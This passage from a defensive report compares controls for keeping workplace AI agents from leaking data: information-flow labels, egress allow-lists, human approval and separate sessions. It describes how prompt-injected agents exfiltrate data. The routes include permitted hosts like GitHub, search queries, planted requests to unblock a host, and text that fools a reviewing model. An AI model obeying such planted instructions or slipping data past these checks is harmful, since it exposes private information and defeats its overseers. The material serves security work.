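An agent may paraphrase a contract, base a decision on it or store a note about it, and simple tracking can then lose the connection to the original. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tracker that follows changes of wording, influence on decisions and notes that survive between sessions. In 400 test scenarios, it detected data moving from source to destination substantially better than FIDES did. It works offline, so a company could use it to investigate a false note in an agent's memory but not to stop the agent from acting on one.

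*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) puts its checks in code that runs before data leaves. The code lists every record that appears in a tool's results and compares those records with the destination when the agent tries to send something. A content checker then looks for paraphrases of the records and coded references to them. The list doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation of its task, but the content checker is a prompted model, so the defence still relies partly on a model's judgement.

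In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES, which began as research, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes labels that mark content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The software carries these labels through tool calls automatically. Public and private labels would not be enough for the company of 400, because its legal and project channels are both private but have different members. Microsoft's documentation lists a third kind of label, based on user identity, which could help distinguish the two channels.

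Microsoft has also described prototypes for its GitHub Copilot command-line agent and for MCP. One of its examples is a GitHub attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. The prototypes are tools for developers, and a company that has bought a Slack agent from another vendor can't simply switch them on.

### Restricting where the agent can send data

Egress control limits where an agent can send data, and it needs no labels. It usually relies on an allow-list of network addresses. A proxy, such as Claude Tag's Agent Proxy, blocks requests to any other address. If an attacker tells the agent to send a contract price to an unlisted server, the price doesn't reach that server, even if the model follows the instruction.

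The list restricts where the agent can send data but not what it sends. Data can therefore leak through a permitted host, as it did through GitHub in the case of the screenshots and through a Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

Default settings can let an agent reach more sites than an administrator expects. According to Anthropic, a new Claude Tag environment can reach a documented set of package registries and developer sites before anyone has configured it. An administrator can choose a stricter setting. They can also limit the types of request Claude may send to a host, but that doesn't stop data from leaving in a web address.

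Connected tools might bypass the proxy. Claude Tag's web search runs on Anthropic's servers, so the proxy's rules don't apply to it, and requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy. A search term could contain private data, although an attacker would also need some way to see it. Check Point's September 2026 finding about ChatGPT is further evidence that data can leave even when an agent's internet access is blocked.

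Network rules also don't apply to the agent's replies in Slack, so egress control is much better at stopping outsiders than at stopping colleagues.

OpenAI advises companies to test tools together as well as individually. Access to sensitive data is more dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can send messages outside the company, and an agent that can run commands with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. An administrator who approved each tool separately could miss both problems.

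The list of allowed hosts needs upkeep because legitimate tasks fail when a host is missing. Claude names the blocked host in the thread so that an administrator can add it. But a planted instruction could trigger the same notice, and an administrator who adds every host on request would unblock the attacker's host too.

### Asking a person to approve

A company can also require a person's approval before the agent posts, sends or changes anything. A lawyer can then stop a draft that mentions an acquisition even if every permission and label is correct, a judgment that none of the automatic controls can make.

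Human approval of an agent's output comes after the agent has read the data. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each reply can stop a bad one from going out, but this "does not undo the sensitive read". The customer's details are already in the agent's context and could still end up in a log, a stored note or a request to another tool. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

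People also get used to approving. Suppose Jordan reviews 50 posts a week and one in a thousand is harmful. He would see a harmful one about every 20 weeks, after approving nearly a thousand good ones. Most of the paid participants in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in normal-looking text, as Alice did in her reply to Bob.

Better approval prompts can help. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The prompt "Post a summary of the venue contract where 400 people can read it" would give Jordan more reason to stop than "Allow Slack?"

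A company can also ask people for approval less often. With information-flow control, software could allow actions that the data's labels permit and ask a person only about the rest. Microsoft reports that its earlier research reduced the need for human intervention this way. Jordan might then see two unusual requests a week instead of 50 routine ones.

A second model could also approve the agent's actions in place of a person, and Meta is researching oversight agents that could one day do this. OpenAI treats a model's review as advice and says it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. OpenAI's position is safer until such models can withstand attackers who adapt to them, because planted text that deceives the first model might also deceive the second.

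### Comparison with public-only access

The controls protect against different failures, and a company can use several together:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-only access | Leaks from private sources, since the agent cannot open them | Secrets in public channels, pasted private text and harmful changes | Help with private work |
| Permission intersection | People who use the agent to read what they cannot open | Prompt injection and replies that others should not see | Matching accounts across systems, and jobs with no asker |
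| Separate sessions | Planted text reaching the session that holds private data | Instructions in summaries or shared memory | Extra work to carry results across |
| One-way switch | Sending private data out after reading untrusted text | False answers, and links in replies unless software removes them | The agent cannot post or act on its result |
| Information-flow control | Sending labelled data to the wrong readers, and changes based on untrusted text | Wrong labels, false summaries and leaks through the choice of action | Labelling, and a share of legitimate tasks |
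| Egress control | Requests to unlisted servers | Permitted hosts, some connected tools and colleagues | Maintaining the list |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Hidden data, routine approval and the original read | Delay and attention |
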